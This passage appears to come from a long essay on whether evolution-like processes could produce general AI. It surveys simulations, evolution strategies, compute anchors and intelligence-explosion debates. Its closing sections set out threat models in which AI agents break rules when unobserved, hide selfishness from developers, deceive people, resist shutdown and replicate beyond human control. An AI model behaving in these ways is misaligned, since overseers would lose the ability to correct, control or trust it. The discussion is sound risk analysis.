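Another way to enrich a world is to fill it with agents that can already read, write and plan. *TerraLingua* describes a simulation in which twenty agents, each controlled by a language model, start on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. They have to find food, they live for at most 100 time steps, and they can have offspring if they have enough energy. They can also leave written notes, which other agents can read, edit or destroy even after the writer has died. This gives the world a form of niche construction.

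The notes built on one another. Under standard conditions, their longest line of descent averaged 175 generations, and the population survived an average of 1,671 of a possible 3,000 time steps. One run produced notes with orders for everyone to report to a command post, then declarations of independence, and then a threat to punish unauthorised collaboration.

Easier conditions did not help. With plentiful food and a longer memory, populations lasted only 419 steps on average, and the longest lines of notes averaged 102 generations. When the instructions encouraged creativity, agents wrote many notes but neglected to eat or reproduce, and their populations died out after 108 steps on average. Populations that could not see the notes lasted longest, at 2,251 steps. So a lasting record let the agents accumulate ideas, but there is no sign that it helped them survive. Each condition had only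 five runs, and survival times varied widely.

A language model also rated each note's novelty compared with earlier notes. Most got zero. "Hello, I'm alive!" got the maximum of five because it appeared at the very start.

The language model that controlled the agents never changed. Offspring inherited slightly altered personality traits, such as openness and dominance, but their ability to plan and write came from training on human text. So the simulation can show what a lasting record adds to agents that are already capable, but not whether a world like this would produce capable agents from simple ones.

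The other systems don't test that either. Hide-and-seek and XLand used gradient training, which calculates how to adjust each connection in a network to improve its score. The hide-and-seek agents all shared one network, so there was no population of variants to select from. POET is closer to evolution, because it tries 512 randomly altered copies of a walker's network at each step and moves the network towards the better ones. But people decided how the walkers were scored.

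| System | Where new problems come from | How the agents change | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | Opponents that are also learning | Gradient training | A score for hiding or seeking |
| POET | Random changes to obstacle courses | Random variation and scoring | A score for walking |
| XLand | Generated worlds, games and other players | Gradient training | The kinds of world and goal |
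| *TerraLingua* | Scarce food, other agents and their notes | Mutation of personality traits | A model trained on human text |

### How to tell whether a world is rich enough

For the unguided version of the argument, a world is rich enough if survival and copying within it keep favouring more general problem-solving. An experimenter could test this by starting with simple self-replicating programs, without scoring them or giving them human text, and saving copies at intervals. She would then give the saved programs problems that don't exist in their world, with equal time to learn each one. If later programs learn faster than earlier ones, evolution is improving something more general than their skill at living in that world.

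Some evidence already suggests that richer surroundings can have this effect. Stanford HAI, an AI institute, describes an experiment by Agrim Gupta and colleagues in which simulated bodies evolved while their controllers learned to move them. Bodies that evolved in more complex environments learned new tasks faster and better. But the researchers chose the task that decided which bodies reproduced, so the experiment doesn't show that survival alone would have favoured fast learners.

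One improvement wouldn't be enough, since hide-and-seek produced several before improvement stopped. Later programs would have to keep doing better than earlier ones on unfamiliar problems as the run got longer, and this would have to happen in repeated runs. The experimenter could also use Enhanced POET's ranking test to check that the world was still producing new kinds of problem and not just harder versions of old ones. If the programs didn't improve, the world might have too little in it, or the run might be too short.

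If a world passed, the experimenter could simplify its physics, erase the lasting changes or cut the links between habitats, and see which of these stopped the improvement. These tests could find the least detailed world that works, which Sempere asked for and Ahuja and Schmidt could not estimate from biology.

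## How directed search and trained networks compare

No one has evolved general intelligence in a computer, but people have built increasingly capable AI by other means. Some methods made random changes to short programs and rewarded success, while others train large networks on human writing. Comparing these methods shows how much guidance they needed before they produced anything impressive.

### A search that lost to chance

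In 1958, Richard Friedberg described an attempt to make a computer improve its own program. The machine tried many 64-instruction programs on simple tasks, such as checking whether two bits were both 1. At each position in the program, it came to favour the instruction that had appeared there most often in successful runs. It learned to solve some very easy problems, but the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have.

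Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, changed the scoring and the way the machine generated programs, and started some runs with a few useful instructions. The machine then did only a little worse than chance. They concluded that scoring instructions could help, because machines that scored them generally beat machines that didn't. Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement had simply made the search take larger steps, which made it more random and so brought its performance closer to chance.

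Minsky blamed two problems. One was what he called the "mesa phenomenon", in which a small change to a program usually makes either no difference or a very large one. The fitness landscape is mostly flat as a result, so a search that takes small steps moves around without gaining any information.

The other was credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a program made it succeed. In the four-instruction language from the first section, two programs compute 4x + 3: "add one, double, double, subtract one" and "double, add one, double, add one". If a machine scores the instructions in each position separately, "add one" and "double" both score well in first place, and "add one" and "subtract one" both score well in last place. The scores don't show which instructions belong together, and only two of the eight ways to combine the successful ones compute 4x + 3.

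Natural selection avoids this mistake because it acts on whole organisms. Friedberg's results are therefore poor evidence against evolving code, though the flat landscape would hinder any search that takes small steps. The clearest success in the 1959 work came from dividing a problem into parts and solving them in turn, without scoring instructions. Minsky concluded that a learning machine needs a graded series of problems, because otherwise it would need advanced abilities from the start, or "fantastic exploratory processes found perhaps only in the history of organic evolution". The later Avida experiments fit this view, since the hardest function evolved only when easier ones were also rewarded.

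### Evolving a way to learn

Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in the early 1990s, applies an evolutionary algorithm to whole programs and often swaps sections between them. In 1994, Samy Bengio and colleagues used it to search for a learning rule, built from basic arithmetic operations, for a network of four artificial neurons.

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve entire learning algorithms in *AutoML-Zero*. Their programs worked on a small memory of numbers, vectors and matrices, using up to 65 operations, most of them no harder than high-school mathematics. The computer repeatedly picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them with a change, and deleted the oldest program in the population.

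Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in 10^7 did better than a standard method. Evolutionary search found such programs five times as efficiently as random sampling, and its advantage grew on harder problems.

An experiment by Real and colleagues supports the idea that selection favours learning when conditions vary too much for a fixed response. The evolving programs had to reproduce the outputs of a small "teacher" network, with a different teacher for each task. With only one task, evolution copied the teacher's settings into the program. With 100 tasks, no fixed settings would work, and evolution found backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks.

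But the researchers had made this search much easier by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixing the length of the programs to match a known solution. A second experiment allowed nearly all the operations and began with empty programs. The task was to tell apart pairs of object types in tiny photographs. The experiment ran on 10,000 processor cores, which would test roughly 10^13 programs in five days at the typical speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core. The best program classified 84.06% of new images correctly, against 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network. It also computed its gradient correctly and used several techniques that researchers had already invented, such as adding noise to its inputs.

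People supplied a lot here too. They divided every program into three parts, for setting up, predicting and learning. They wrote the loop that showed each program examples and gave the right answers only to its learning part, and they chose the tasks and the score. Afterwards they tuned the evolved program's constants, and sometimes had to rewrite a line by hand before it would work on new tasks. So evolution discovered how to learn from labelled examples after people had arranged for the programs to receive the right answers, which unguided evolution would not provide.

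Evolutionary algorithms have also contributed little to the most capable AI. In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) found that they had brought only limited improvements to machine learning, though engineers use them widely for other problems. He attributed this partly to badly designed encodings and fitness functions. He still wanted more investment in them, because most of the computation behind human intelligence happened during evolution rather than during any person's lifetime.

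### What a gradient adds

Most neural networks learn by gradient training. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that set the strength of its connections. The gradient gives, for each weight, how quickly the score would change if that weight increased slightly. Backpropagation calculates the whole gradient by working backwards through the network from the error in its output. This takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network once. Training then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that improves the score.

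Selection gets much less information from each trial than backpropagation does. If a mutant differs from its parent in a billion weights and scores better, the score doesn't show which changes helped. Backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error, which solves Minsky's credit-assignment problem for networks.

An evolution strategy, a type of evolutionary algorithm, can estimate the gradient by trying many mutants. It starts from a list of weights μ, creates N mutants by adding random changes σv₁, σv₂ and so on, and measures each one's score f. It then moves μ in the direction

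(1/Nσ) × Σ vᵢ f(μ + σvᵢ).

Changes that led to high scores count for more in this sum, so on average it points in the direction of improvement, but any single estimate is noisy. If the score changes linearly and each trial measures the slope in one random direction, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(N/(N + d)), where N is the number of trials and d is the number of weights. A cosine of 1 means the directions match, and 0 means they are at right angles. With a million trials and a billion weights, the cosine is about 0.03. Reaching even 0.7 takes as many trials as there are weights. Minsky had already noted that the sampling needed for such a search grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

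Training a language model also provides more frequent feedback than natural selection does. Training scores the model's prediction of every word or word fragment, so a passage of a thousand fragments provides a thousand corrections. In natural selection, the feedback is the number of offspring an animal leaves, and much of that is due to luck.

Gradient training has this advantage only when a useful gradient can be calculated. An instruction in an ordinary program can't be halfway between "add one" and "subtract one", so backpropagation can't improve the programs in Tierra or Avida. Selection works on anything that can be copied and compared, so it applies more widely than gradient training, but it is far less efficient where both work.

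### A million mutants

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent test of that difference in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. Giving every mutant its own random change to every weight takes too much memory, so they built each set of changes by multiplying two short lists of random numbers. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 17 million. For models with billions of weights, this made training about a hundred times faster than with ordinary evolution strategies.

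They used the method to train a small language model from scratch, with up to 1,048,576 mutants per step on a single graphics processor (GPU). The best version needed an average of 3.40 bits to encode each byte of unfamiliar text, where fewer bits are better. A network with the same number of layers and the same width, trained with a basic form of gradient descent, needed 3.58 bits. But the largest population used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as gradient descent.

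The two networks also had different designs and number formats, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Both were weak language models. Random guessing would need 8 bits per byte, while large language models need less than 1. The experiment still shows that a big enough population can learn a lot from limited data, and that a population of two does much worse.

The method's most impressive results have come from models already trained on human text. Sarkar and colleagues raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13% to 30% after 12 hours on 32 GPUs. On a number puzzle, a smaller model reached 35% with this method and 23% with a widely used gradient method, given the same hardware and time. Gradient training has less of an advantage on such tasks, because the only feedback may be whether the final answer is right. Kaya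 and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, later halved the number of trials needed for each random direction. For the same running time, their version did significantly better in 11 of 14 tests on models of up to 14 billion weights, and significantly worse in none.

These results support blind evolution less than the word "evolution" suggests. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, if the mutations are small enough, their update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows. All the mutants also come from the same central network and are discarded after each step, so no lineages compete or diverge. The method is best understood as a computationally intensive way to estimate a gradient when calculating it is difficult or impossible.

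### Reading the success of trained models

Today's most capable models learned first by predicting human text and then by practising on tasks with scored answers. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which models completed tasks that take a person hours and were close to completing tasks that take a full day. Most of these tasks involve software, so the result doesn't show that models match people in virtually every domain, but nothing that evolved from self-replicating code has come close to this level of performance.

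They reached this level with far less computation than evolution used. The largest known training run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) describes another of Cotra's comparisons, which counts only the computation a person's brain does while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, that is 10^24 FLOP, or about 1/500 of the largest run.

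An optimist can take the success of neural networks as confirmation that intelligence is not too hard to engineer. It is good evidence for premise (3a), that engineers can match a search that was not especially lucky. The observation selection effect that weakens the evidence from our own evolution doesn't apply here, because we would still exist if neural networks had failed to learn. Their success should therefore surprise anyone who thought that workable algorithms for general problem-solving were extremely rare.

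A sceptic can reply that the models learned from text written by people, whose brains had evolved and whose cultures had accumulated knowledge over thousands of years. A model trained on a geometry textbook doesn't have to invent geometry, or evolve in a world where geometry helps it survive. Blind search would have to produce most of that knowledge as well as the ability to learn.

The optimist's case would be stronger if models had become equally general without human data. So far, the clearest successes without it are narrow. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, but people gave it the rules and it learned only those games. The sceptic is right that trained models don't test blind search. But these models do weaken one reason for doubting it, because they show that systems that can solve many kinds of problem are not extremely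 rare among large networks.

### Learning code or trained weights

How a training run compares with evolution depends on what in AI corresponds to a genome. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, considers two possibilities. If a genome is like a set of trained weights, then evolution is like a training run. If it is like the code for a learning algorithm, then a training run is more like an animal's lifetime, and evolution corresponds to the work of the people who write the code. Byrnes favoured the comparison with code and expected people to write the learning algorithm. An evolutionary search for one would take a lot of computation, because testing each candidate properly means letting it learn for a long time.

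The size of the genome supports Byrnes's argument. A human brain has about 10^15 connections between neurons, but the genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or about one bit for every 170,000 connections. The genome can't specify each connection, so most of the detail must come from development and learning. The comparison isn't perfect, because animals also inherit specific behaviour. A foal can stand within hours of birth, which is more like a network starting with some weights already trained.

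If Byrnes is right, engineers did most of evolution's job when they designed the networks and training methods, and their thinking isn't counted in FLOP. The gap between 5 × 10^26 and 10^41 FLOP therefore doesn't mean that gradient training did that job with less compute. On this view, *AutoML-Zero* is a closer parallel to evolution than any language model, because it searched for the learning code itself.

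### Whether evolution's cost predicts anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that engineers and evolution work so differently that the resources evolution used don't predict what engineers will need. For example, the fact that a brain runs on about 20 watts is no reason to expect human-level AI to arrive when computers use 20 watts.

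The record since then supports him about the evolution anchor, at least as a prediction of how much computation engineers would need. But if the computation evolution used doesn't predict what engineers need, then engineers' success with less computation doesn't show that evolution could succeed with less too. The anchor is still a rough guide to the computation needed to rerun evolution.

Cotra's overall forecast went wrong for a different reason. In 2020, Cotra gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, which many forecasters now consider late. Alexander's 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. Later estimates suggest that efficiency tripled each year. Over ten years, the assumed rate would multiply efficiency by about 14, and the later estimate by about 60,000.

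Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure was 10^41, as his 2022 review correctly reported. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because he found that the forecast hardly changed when he kept only the anchor based on a human brain and tasks lasting hours to days. He also noted that Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to make Cotra's calculations irrelevant, and that none had arrived by 2026. Engineers avoided needing as much computation as evolution used, mainly by improving a method they already had.

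### Bringing selection back

Some researchers still want to automate more of the design. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn how to produce general AI instead of relying on people to invent and combine its parts. These algorithms would search for network designs and learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which agents learn. Clune considered generating the environments the hardest part.

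Clune's main evidence was the history of computer vision. Researchers spent years designing ways for programs to detect edges and textures, until networks that learned their own features outperformed these programs around 2012. He expected the same to happen to the design of AI itself. He also argued that his approach was the only one "that we are certain can work", because evolution had already produced human minds.

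Evolution on Earth produced general intelligence, but that doesn't guarantee that Clune's algorithms would. They would keep only the features of evolution that researchers considered important, and the researchers might leave out something essential. Clune acknowledged that evolution had used "unfathomable amounts of computation" and that designing AI by hand was more compute-efficient. He thought his approach would probably succeed first, but was very uncertain. He also allowed that designing AI by hand might require only a few building blocks instead of hundreds, and the success of large networks trained on text suggests that this was the better guess.

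Clune rejected the label "evolutionary approach" because gradient methods could do much of the searching. He also doubted that anyone could evolve general intelligence by scoring it directly. Bacteria would all fail an IQ test, so selection could not use their scores to favor some over others. He preferred to generate an expanding range of problems, each within reach of some existing agent, as POET does with obstacle courses.

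In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) propose starting from trained models. They call a system open-ended if an observer keeps finding its products both novel and learnable. The products are novel if, however many the observer has seen, there is always a later one that it predicts with a higher average error. They are learnable if seeing more of the earlier products always reduces that error. A television showing random static stops being novel once the observer has learned the odds. One that keeps switching to unrelated random patterns isn't learnable, because earlier patterns don't help predict later ones.

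By this definition, a model trained on a fixed set of data isn't open-ended, since an observer could eventually learn everything about the data. AlphaGo is open-ended to human players, but only at Go. DeepMind's AdA also qualifies for a while, but its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues argue that combining trained models with open-ended search could overcome both limits, and that this may be only a few steps away.

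Their proposal includes a form of evolution in which language models provide both the variation and the selection. A model can generate sensible changes to a program and pick out the results people would find interesting. This answers Schützenberger's objection that random changes to code usually break it, but only because the model has learned from code that people wrote. Such a system could be the first to produce new kinds of ability indefinitely. It would still be a directed search, so its success would not show that random copying errors and survival could do the same.

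## What the argument implies about risk from self-improving AI

An AI that could do AI research might help design its successor, which might be even better at designing the one after that. I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that this would cause an "intelligence explosion" and produce machines far more intelligent than people. Later writers have used evolution to argue that self-improvement would be fast, and that AI shaped by selection would be selfish. Neither conclusion follows just because evolution produced intelligence. How fast AI could improve depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, and whether it would be selfish depends on what determines which AIs get copied.

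### Human brains as evidence

Evolution's success makes self-improving AI somewhat more likely. It produced people, who can design AI, so a physical system can have that ability, and an AI that matched people in every domain would have it too. But natural selection is not an intelligence redesigning itself. Better brains helped animals survive, yet selection still worked without foresight, and no animal used its brain to design a better one for its offspring.

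Eliezer Yudkowsky argues instead from the rate at which our ancestors' brains improved. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his exchange with Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages split only six or seven million years ago, which is about 1% of the time since the first animals appeared. Selection worked the same way in that period as it had before, so better brains apparently didn't require exponentially more selection. Yet the changes were enough to take our ancestors from simple tools to spacecraft. Yudkowsky reasons that if blind selection gained so much from modest changes to a brain, an AI that understood its own design could gain more, because each improvement would also make it better at designing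 improvements.

The size of that payoff is weak evidence, because nobody would be discussing it if better brains had done little for our ancestors. The speed of the change from an ape's brain to ours is stronger evidence that the path wasn't very hard, because a hard step would probably have taken much longer. But this evidence covers only brains up to the human level, and the next improvements could be much harder to find.

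Brains also explain only part of human dominance. People had brains of modern size for more than 100,000 years before farming, but the population stayed below ten million throughout that time. About eight billion people are alive now, with brains no larger, and most of that growth came from accumulated knowledge. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich attribute human dominance to intelligence, "in particular collective intelligence". If they are right, a lone AI that improved its own design might gain less than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests.

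Hanson's opposing case starts from the history of tools. He imagines a company called UberTool, which plans to secretly use its tools to improve one another until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968, Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team didn't become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

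Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Information also leaks, so competitors can copy whoever is ahead. He thinks this is why farming and industry spread more evenly than some earlier innovations, such as our form of life, which seems to have eliminated all others on Earth.

Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's tools didn't feed back strongly enough into the people using them. He attributes the rise of human brains to cumulative advantage and to what he calls recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Hanson doesn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

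AI progress so far fits Hanson's account of where improvements come from, since large networks advanced mainly through many refinements of one method. But Engelbart's failure is a poor guide to what would happen if an AI could do a researcher's job. Such an AI would make the feedback much stronger than the mouse did, because the mouse could not do Engelbart's job.

### Whether the gains would keep growing

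Suppose an AI's first redesign makes it 10% better, and each later redesign achieves r times the percentage gain of the one before. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the AI never gets more than about 21% better in total. If r is 1, it gains 10% every time and is about 117 times better after fifty redesigns. Human evolution doesn't provide an estimate of r, because the brains that natural selection improved did not make the selection process itself any better.

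In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not shown that growth would continue for long enough. His main targets are Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. Chalmers proposed that as a system becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing other intelligent systems grows in proportion, which amounts to saying that r stays at 1 or above. As an example, he suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to the large difference between inventing a computer and inventing nothing important.

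Thorstad objects that this is one observation, from a time when the easy discoveries were still available, and that intelligence is not the same as the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. The first objection also applies to Yudkowsky's evidence, since the change from apes to humans is one stretch of a curve, and fast growth there could slow down later.

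Bostrom's model divides the effort that goes into improving an AI, weighted by its quality, by the difficulty of improving it further:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

If I is the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, even a constant effort produces exponential growth. Suppose that effort alone would double I every 18 months. Now let the AI contribute as much as people do at the start, and let its contribution grow in proportion to I. With I = 1 at the start, the equation becomes

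dI/dt = cI(1 + I), where c = (ln 2)/18 per month.

Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18 and becomes infinite at month 18. No real quantity can become infinite, so the model has to fail at some point, and Thorstad thinks it would fail early.

He points out that Bostrom took both assumptions from the history of computer hardware, which doesn't support either. Chips improved exponentially between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry devoted far more people and money to them, while research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. Better hardware also brings less than proportional gains in ability. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

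Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI could do nine-tenths of a research project instantly but could not speed up the rest, the project would go only ten times as fast. Energy, factories and the laws of physics impose further limits. These limits don't prove that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and Thorstad doesn't say they do. He argues that the claim that one will happen is unusual enough to need strong evidence, and that its defenders haven't provided it.

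One part of Thorstad's case is now weaker. He invited defenders to name a measure of ability that has consistently grown exponentially, and METR has since measured one, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, which has been doubling every few months. But the computation used for training has also grown about fivefold a year, so this rapid progress doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one easier. Whether it does depends on how much of the research AI itself can do.

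### Research automation is directed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how much its coding agents speed up its own research. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

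This is the beginning of the feedback Good described, though the uneven success rates also illustrate Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If agents instantly did 46% of all research work and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". He also reports that researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on agents, while the median researcher at OpenAI uses about $2,400 worth.

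The self-improvement already under way is guided, unlike blind evolution. People choose the research goals, agents propose changes that they have some reason to think will help, and test results and researchers' judgment determine which changes are kept. A company with a large data centre has little reason to switch to random copying errors. Rerunning evolution would take far more computation than any existing site could perform, and might still produce only programs that copy themselves quickly. Blind evolution from simple programs is therefore not a realistic route to general intelligence at present.

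Directed research can include evolutionary algorithms. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, a language model rewrites a coding agent chosen from an archive. The new agent then takes programming tests, and a higher score makes it more likely to be chosen for rewriting in turn. Because the agents write code, a better agent may also be better at rewriting itself. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that systems like this are moving from what they call a breeder scenario toward an ecosystem scenario. Maarten Boudry replies that people still choose the tests. He is right about the present system, but it would be much harder to control if its agents could also decide where to run.

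Even a system that took full control of its own improvement would not necessarily evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich point out that an intelligent AI could choose its changes with foresight, as engineers do. An intelligence explosion, if one happened, could therefore be dangerous without natural selection, so evidence about blind evolution, whether from plateaus or the fossil record, has little bearing on that danger.

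### Why selection might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023) makes a separate argument about the character of AI rather than its intelligence. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he argues that competition will make the most influential AIs selfish. He calls an AI's behaviour selfish if it spreads the AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense.

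He imagines companies adapting AI agents to their own needs. Some tell their agents never to break the law, and others tell them not to get caught. The second group of agents has more options, so it tends to do better, and other companies copy it. Managers check the agents' work less and less as months pass without a mistake, and companies that insist on checking fall behind their competitors. Eventually agents help to design their successors, and people lose influence over what those successors are like. One careful developer can't prevent this if less careful ones build agents that outcompete its own.

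Hendrycks doesn't assume that AIs will reproduce like animals. Inheritance requires only some resemblance between one version and the next, which a company provides when it reuses a successful design or trains a new model on an old one's output. He supports this with the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of any trait. Let z be 1 for an agent that breaks rules when nobody is likely to notice and 0 for one that doesn't, and let w be the number of copies an agent leaves. If copying is exact, the share of rule-breakers changes in one generation by

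Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of copies and the covariance, Cov, is positive if rule-breakers leave more copies than the others. Suppose half the agents are rule-breakers, which leave 1.2 copies each while the others leave 1. The covariance is 0.05 and the average is 1.1, so the share of rule-breakers rises to 54.5%. After ten generations it is 86%.

Hendrycks expects AI generations to pass quickly, perhaps millions or billions in a human lifetime. Millions is plausible even for a large model. Copying a terabyte at ten gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes, which allows roughly three million successive copies in eighty years. But selection also requires time for differences between copies to affect their success, which may take much longer than copying.

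The equation doesn't determine which agents will leave more copies. If developers catch so many rule-breakers that they leave only 0.8 copies each, the covariance becomes negative, and the rule-breakers' share falls from half to about 10% in ten generations. Hendrycks therefore has good reason to say that selection can act on AI, but his conclusion about selfishness depends on what companies, customers and regulators reward.

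### Domesticated and feral AI

Boudry and Friederich base their reply on that gap. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet the conditions for selection. Yet breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Hendrycks says the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that both satisfy the minimal definition, but argue that the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve.

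A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Current AI is domesticated by this definition, because people decide which models to build and release. GPT-4 didn't make slightly altered copies of itself that competed to become GPT-5. Unlike with most animals, developers can also borrow features from any other system and replace a whole design at once instead of changing it gradually. Both differences give natural selection less influence over the result.

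Domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. An army could breed AI for killing, just as people have bred dogs for fighting. The key feature of domestication is that breeders' wishes, and not survival alone, determine which traits spread.

Hendrycks could answer that in a competitive market, nobody gets to select for what they really want. Boudry and Friederich offer aviation as a counterexample. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for accidents. The security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. The example shows that competition doesn't always erode safety. But plane crashes are obvious, and investigators can usually find the cause. Harm from AI may be harder to trace, and may fall on people who neither buy nor use it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more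 uses than aircraft, and that engineers understand its workings less well.

An AI might also realise what its breeders are looking for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would have to be selfish already to want to do this, so deception can't explain how selfishness first evolved. For selection to produce selfishness, they argue, AIs would have to become a little more selfish in each generation without developers ever noticing and responding. This is a good reply to Hendrycks. However, some researchers expect an AI with almost any goal to resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve its goal once it was off. Boudry and Friederich set that argument aside because it doesn't involve evolution.

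They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if control failed. AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time or money could evolve to protect themselves and resist people. The processes discussed so far differ as follows:

| Process | Source of changes | What determines which versions persist |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Copying errors | Survival and copying in a shared memory |
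| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model | Programming tests that people chose |
| OpenAI's automated research | Researchers and AI agents | Tests and researchers' decisions |
| AI in control of its own redesign | The AI | The AI's own criteria |
| Feral AI | Copying errors or deliberate changes | Survival and copying in the open environment |

### The 2026 exchange

In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry place the danger in the ecosystem scenario, where, according to the abstract in The Living Library, selfish replication "reliably" leads to cheating, parasitism and deception. Tierra's parasites are an example in very simple programs. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also thought Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestic animals was too reassuring.

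Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield or fur colour, which don't help an animal escape, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it escape. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives this as a reason to expect breeding itself to weaken control. Anyone can also copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so no single breeder is in charge. A company may select for docility, but platforms that use its model may then select for whatever keeps people's attention, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers.

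In *Domesticated, not feral*, a *PNAS* response condensed from his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argued that many breeders with different aims are still breeders. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops and dogs without a central plan, and produced many varieties instead of one selfish type. If a criminal breeds an AI to attack computers, the harm comes from the criminal's aims, not from blind selection. Boudry also pointed out that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

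The chess example is weak, because skill at chess gives a program no means of escaping control. Skill at writing software is more relevant, and developers now select for it. Boudry's point about many breeders is better, but it mainly concerns who is to blame. People may start the spread of a harmful model and still be unable to stop it if nobody can recall the copies.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeders will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and so could miss rare but catastrophic failures. The statistics support this concern. A model that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about three in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level, which would mean about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders also judged by behaviour and appearance, long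 before anyone understood genes, though he accepts that this carries some risk. But a company can put the same flawed model into use everywhere at once, whereas a breeder's mistake usually affects only a few animals at a time.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry thinks that language models only reproduce patterns of deception from human writing. In biology, deception benefits the deceiver's genes, but a deployed model doesn't leave more copies by deceiving someone. This is a reason to doubt that current deception evolved, though it is less of a reason to dismiss the danger, because a false statement can mislead people whatever its origin. Successful deception would also start to affect copying if an AI could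 use it to keep its copies running.

Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution does harm too, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete control over AI reproduction. They therefore agree on the most important rule and disagree mainly about how soon it will matter.

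### When selection would become dangerous

An evolving AI could cause harm without general intelligence. Müller and colleagues give the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain. *Robot Evolution*, an article on the ethics of evolving physical robots, argues that machines with only an animal's intelligence could do significant harm because of their bodies or their numbers. A program that multiplied efficiently could use up computing resources that people need.

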